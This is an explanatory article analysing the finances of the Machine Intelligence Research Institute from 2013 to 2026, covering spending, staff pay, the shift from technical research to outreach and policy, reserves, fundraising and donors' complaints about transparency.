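MIRI spent $702,093 in 2013, the year after it sold its conference, and $7,655,642 in 2025. The table splits spending into salaries and everything else, such as rent, contractors, benefits and payroll taxes. It uses ProPublica's figures through 2024 and MIRI's audited statements for 2025.

| Year | Salaries | Other costs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
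| 2013 | $0.30 million | $0.40 million | $0.70 million |
| 2017 | $1.17 million | $0.96 million | $2.12 million |
| 2018 | $1.94 million | $1.72 million | $3.66 million |
| 2019 | $3.21 million | $2.84 million | $6.05 million |
| 2020 | $4.11 million | $3.60 million | $7.72 million |
| 2021 | $3.98 million | $2.83 million | $6.81 million |
| 2022 | $3.54 million | $1.79 million | $5.33 million |
| 2023 | $4.12 million | $2.76 million | $6.88 million |
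| 2024 | $4.31 million | $2.20 million | $6.51 million |
| 2025 | $3.86 million | $3.79 million | $7.66 million |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The salaries for 2017 to 2022 include officers' benefits, which were at most a little over $44,000 a year.

### The research push and its end

Spending tripled between 2013 and 2017, mostly because the salary bill almost quadrupled. MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older Agent Foundations work. The new projects relied much more on hands-on programming, according to MIRI's 2017 review. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, but had added only two by its next fundraiser. It named hiring and a move to new offices as the biggest uncertainties in its budget.

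In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, encouraged software engineers to apply and explained why MIRI would share less of its research. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) describes the new policy as a decision to "default to nondisclosure on new results". After that, outsiders could see how much MIRI was spending but not much of what the new research produced.

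Spending more than tripled again between 2017 and 2020, when MIRI's team was at its largest. Salaries made up a little over half of the increase. MIRI began scaling back the research in late 2020, and by 2022 its annual spending had fallen by $2.4 million. About three-quarters of that cut came from costs other than salaries, so MIRI kept most of its salary spending while it reconsidered its strategy.

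In an EA Forum discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), one of its employees said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". This was a personal opinion about only part of MIRI's research in those years. MIRI spent $20.6 million from 2019 to 2021, and ProPublica's figures don't show how much of that went into the project.

### The move to public warning and policy

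Spending rose by $1.55 million in 2023, the year MIRI began moving into communications and governance research. Its 2024 return lists $232,701 spent lobbying legislators in 2023 and $56,933 in 2024. Both amounts were well below the tax limits for a charity of its size, which were $427,858 in 2023 and $475,435 in 2024.

The change is clearest in the program figures for 2024 and 2025, which come from MIRI's audited statements. The last column gives the middle estimate of its budget for 2026.

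| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research | $3,249,353 | $1,759,293 | $2.3 million |
| Outreach | $1,758,514 | $3,804,017 | $3.2 million |
| Management, general and fundraising | $1,473,253 | $2,092,332 | $2.6 million |

Spending on research fell by 46% in 2025, while spending on outreach more than doubled. MIRI has moved further from its old work than these figures show, because it counts most of its governance work as research. The examples of research in its 2024 return are all governance papers, including one on verifying international agreements about AI development. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical AI safety research.

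However, the change between 2024 and 2025 may have been less sudden than it looks, because the split of salaries between programs is an estimate. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky together earned $836,584 in 2024, and MIRI now counts both as communications staff. If it previously counted much of their work as research, reclassifying their time would explain a good part of the fall.

Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in 2025. It argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It was the communications team's main project that year and, judging by its accounts, MIRI relied heavily on outside help. MIRI's salary bill fell by 10%, but its spending on contractors almost doubled to $1,459,969, of which $988,832 went on outreach. Its advertising spending rose from $250 the year before to $350,309.

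Income from book sales and royalties rose from $6,272 in 2024 to $377,593 in 2025. MIRI (2025) said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had earned, and that book sales would not bring in net income. The audited statements don't list the book's costs separately, but the advertising bill alone nearly equaled the year's book income. Some of that income may have come from other books, since MIRI has published several.

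Spending on offices also rose. MIRI moved to a larger space in 2024, and in 2025 it spent $483,304 on rent and occupancy. It recovered about half of this by charging others $243,975 to share its offices.

### Pay

The table shows four people's reportable compensation, which excludes most benefits. Malo Bourgon was MIRI's chief operating officer for most of this period. He is now its chief executive, and Soares is its president.

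| Year | Edward Kmett | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Nate Soares | Malo Bourgon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | | $125,000 | $70,000 | $79,411 |
| 2018 | $221,795 | $125,000 | $93,333 | $78,891 |
| 2019 | $428,513 | $147,697 | $128,290 | $98,138 |
| 2020 | $399,839 | $149,829 | $129,935 | $99,896 |
| 2021 | $599,902 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $108,186 |
| 2022 | | $188,233 | $166,575 | $146,510 |
| 2023 | | $573,477 | $206,615 | $149,883 |
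| 2024 | | $599,970 | $236,614 | $241,531 |

Kmett is a programmer known for his work in Haskell. MIRI hired him while looking for engineers for its new research, and in 2021 he earned more than three times as much as Yudkowsky. The 2022 return doesn't list him, though it lists an ordinary employee who earned $149,922, so he had probably left before 2022 or early that year.

Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023. His raise of $385,244 was about two-thirds of the increase in MIRI's salary bill that year. In 2024 he earned about two and a half times as much as the chief executive. He also earned slightly more than MIRI received in new contributions, though MIRI was not running a fundraiser that year.

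The 2024 return describes how MIRI approved its leaders' pay but not why it chose these amounts. According to Schedule O, the board received reports on industry salaries, then discussed and voted on the pay of officers and directors. Members with a conflict of interest took no part. Yudkowsky chairs the board, which had five voting members, three of them independent. MIRI left blank the page for further explanation in Schedule J, which covers pay.

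This process matches MIRI's *Compensation Policy*, which requires approval by people without a conflict of interest, data on comparable jobs at similar organisations, and written records. The return doesn't list the employers MIRI used for comparison, which matters because AI companies pay far more than most charities. The policy covers only the chief executive, other officers and key employees, so it may not have applied to Kmett.

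Reportable compensation can also leave out much of what a person received. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher, had $296,735 in reportable pay in 2024 and another $222,834 in the column for other compensation. His total of $519,569 was the second highest at MIRI. Another researcher, Abram Demski, had $132,111 in that column. MIRI didn't explain either amount in the return.

### The jump in "executive compensation"

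ProPublica's page shows MIRI's executive compensation rising from $1,312,328 in 2023 to $3,132,826 in 2024. Most of the increase came from the 2024 figure counting more people. Salaries for all staff, including executives, rose only from $4.12 million to $4.31 million.

The 2023 figure equals the reportable pay of five people: Yudkowsky, Soares, Bourgon, deputy chief executive Alexander Vermeer and research fellow Benya Fallenstein. The same five earned $1,513,779 in 2024, a rise of 15%. The executive figure for 2024 is $405,354 more than the combined reportable pay of all eleven people with salaries on that year's list, which was $2,727,472. Most of the difference may be the other compensation for Garrabrant and Demski, which came to $354,945.

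The executive pay figure included only three people in 2022, so it is a poor guide to how leaders' pay has changed. The amounts for named individuals are much more reliable.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's salary

Yudkowsky's pay came up on the EA Forum in an argument about Mechanize, an AI startup whose founders favour faster AI development. One commenter had suggested that money was influencing the founders' views. Another replied that the same could be said of MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and which would probably lose its donations if the two men decided that AI was safe. The second commenter later explained that this was an argument against such accusations, and did not claim that money had shaped either man's beliefs.

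Others defended the salary by comparing it with pay in the AI industry. One estimated that a safety researcher at OpenAI would start at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Several thought Yudkowsky could earn as much elsewhere and so had little financial reason to keep warning about AI.

Critics answered that even a competitive salary could do harm. One thought accepting $600,000 was unwise because it would damage Yudkowsky's credibility with potential supporters of AI safety work. Another said anyone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky should give most of the extra money to efforts to reduce the danger.

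One commenter believed that a donor had asked for the high salary so that Yudkowsky could afford to change his mind about AI and shut MIRI down. Yudkowsky replied that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, "not through MIRI". As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind, after years of fairly low pay. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. The commenter then accepted that the gift was separate from Yudkowsky's salary.

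Yudkowsky's reply rules out the only specific explanation anyone had offered for his 2023 raise. Industry pay may have been the reason, since the board looked at salary data, but MIRI has not said so.

### Reserves and the two-year target

MIRI aims to keep at least two years of spending in reserve. The table divides its net assets, a rough measure of reserves, by spending in the same year and, separately, by spending in the following year. The 2026 spending figure is the planned budget of $8 million.

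| End of year | Net assets | Years covered at that year's spending | Years covered at the next year's spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | $9.6 million | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2021 | $29.6 million | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | $23.8 million | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | $19.7 million | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | $15.2 million | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | $12.4 million | 1.6 | 1.5 |

MIRI's reserves were well below its target before the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 and fell below it again in 2025. In the years between, MIRI could not have spent all its reserves, because donors had restricted some of the money. At the end of 2023 those restrictions still covered $9,007,567 of its net assets, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025).

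In 2022 net assets fell by $2.43 million more than the year's deficit, almost certainly because MIRI's investments lost value. From 2023 to 2025 its investments gained about $3.5 million, counting both those it sold and those it kept, which made up for the loss. Without these gains MIRI would have ended 2025 with less than $9 million.

MIRI also spent more than it expected. In December 2024 it forecast spending of $5.6 million for that year and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025, and thought its reserves would last just over two years. It spent about $6.5 million in 2024 and $7.7 million in 2025. Even in December 2025, it expected to finish the year at about $7.1 million. The forecasts may have left out non-cash costs such as depreciation, but depreciation was only $142,947 in 2025.

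### The 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of 2026

In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and wanted $16 million, enough to spend $8 million a year for two years. It therefore set a goal of $6 million, and a more ambitious target of $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations. MIRI's budget for 2026 was uncertain, and could exceed $10 million if it hired quickly and took on more projects.

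The fundraiser brought in $1,802,437 from donors and the full match, for a total of $3,402,437, or 57% of the goal. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), this was still its most successful fundraiser. More than two-thirds of the money from donors came in from 25 December onwards, including $582,427 on the last day.

MIRI had not known whether people who paid for its technical research would support its new work. About 350 people gave to the fundraiser. The 155 previous donors provided 62% of the donations, and 195 new donors provided the rest. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations, since it had often received large gifts from cryptocurrency holders when prices were high.

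At least $1.1 million of the fundraiser's total must belong to 2026, because MIRI recorded only $1,471,502 in contributions and $818,454 in grants and contracts for all of 2025, a total of $2,289,956. Much of that $1.1 million or more is probably the matching grant. If MIRI counted all the individual donations in 2025, it recorded at most $487,519 of the match that year.

Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to meet the fundraiser's goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Good Ventures, the partner of Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI under its earlier strategy.

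MIRI said that the fundraiser and these gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves, but did not give the starting figure. At the end of 2025, MIRI had $11,953,059 available to spend within a year. Adding the two gifts and the $1.1 million still to be counted gives about $26 million before any spending in 2026, which is a little more than double the end-of-2025 figure, not triple. That would last more than three years if MIRI spent $8 million a year, or about two and a half if it spent $10 million.

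### Donors' questions about results

Some potential donors have complained that MIRI tells them too little about what their money achieves. When MIRI published its 2024 update, a reader on the EA Forum objected that it said little about the year's work and asked why donors should choose MIRI over similar organisations. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post lacked detail. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, setting up new teams and preparing projects it had not yet announced, and the employee thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper fundraising appeal.

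The proper appeal came a year later and drew a similar complaint. A reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. The reader said that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still give their cost, the hours they took and whether they were still running.

A MIRI employee replied that the institute didn't publish complete lists mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one, and that secrecy mattered less. The employee said that donors who wanted to pay for a specific, measurable result should give less to MIRI, and that those willing to fund experiments already had examples such as its published research and the book.

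The reader objected that other charities also changed direction often but still answered such questions. When asked which projects had succeeded, the employee named the book and the Agent Foundations research, whose ideas had become widely used in the field. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been much less impressed by that research in 2016. The employee could not give outsiders a way to predict how future projects would turn out, and said MIRI tended to decide whether a project was worth doing and then look for the money.

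MIRI publishes its returns, accounts and policies, and its 2025 appeal included a budget for 2026. These documents divide spending into broad categories such as research and outreach, but they don't give the cost of individual projects, which a reader would need in order to judge whether the money was well spent.
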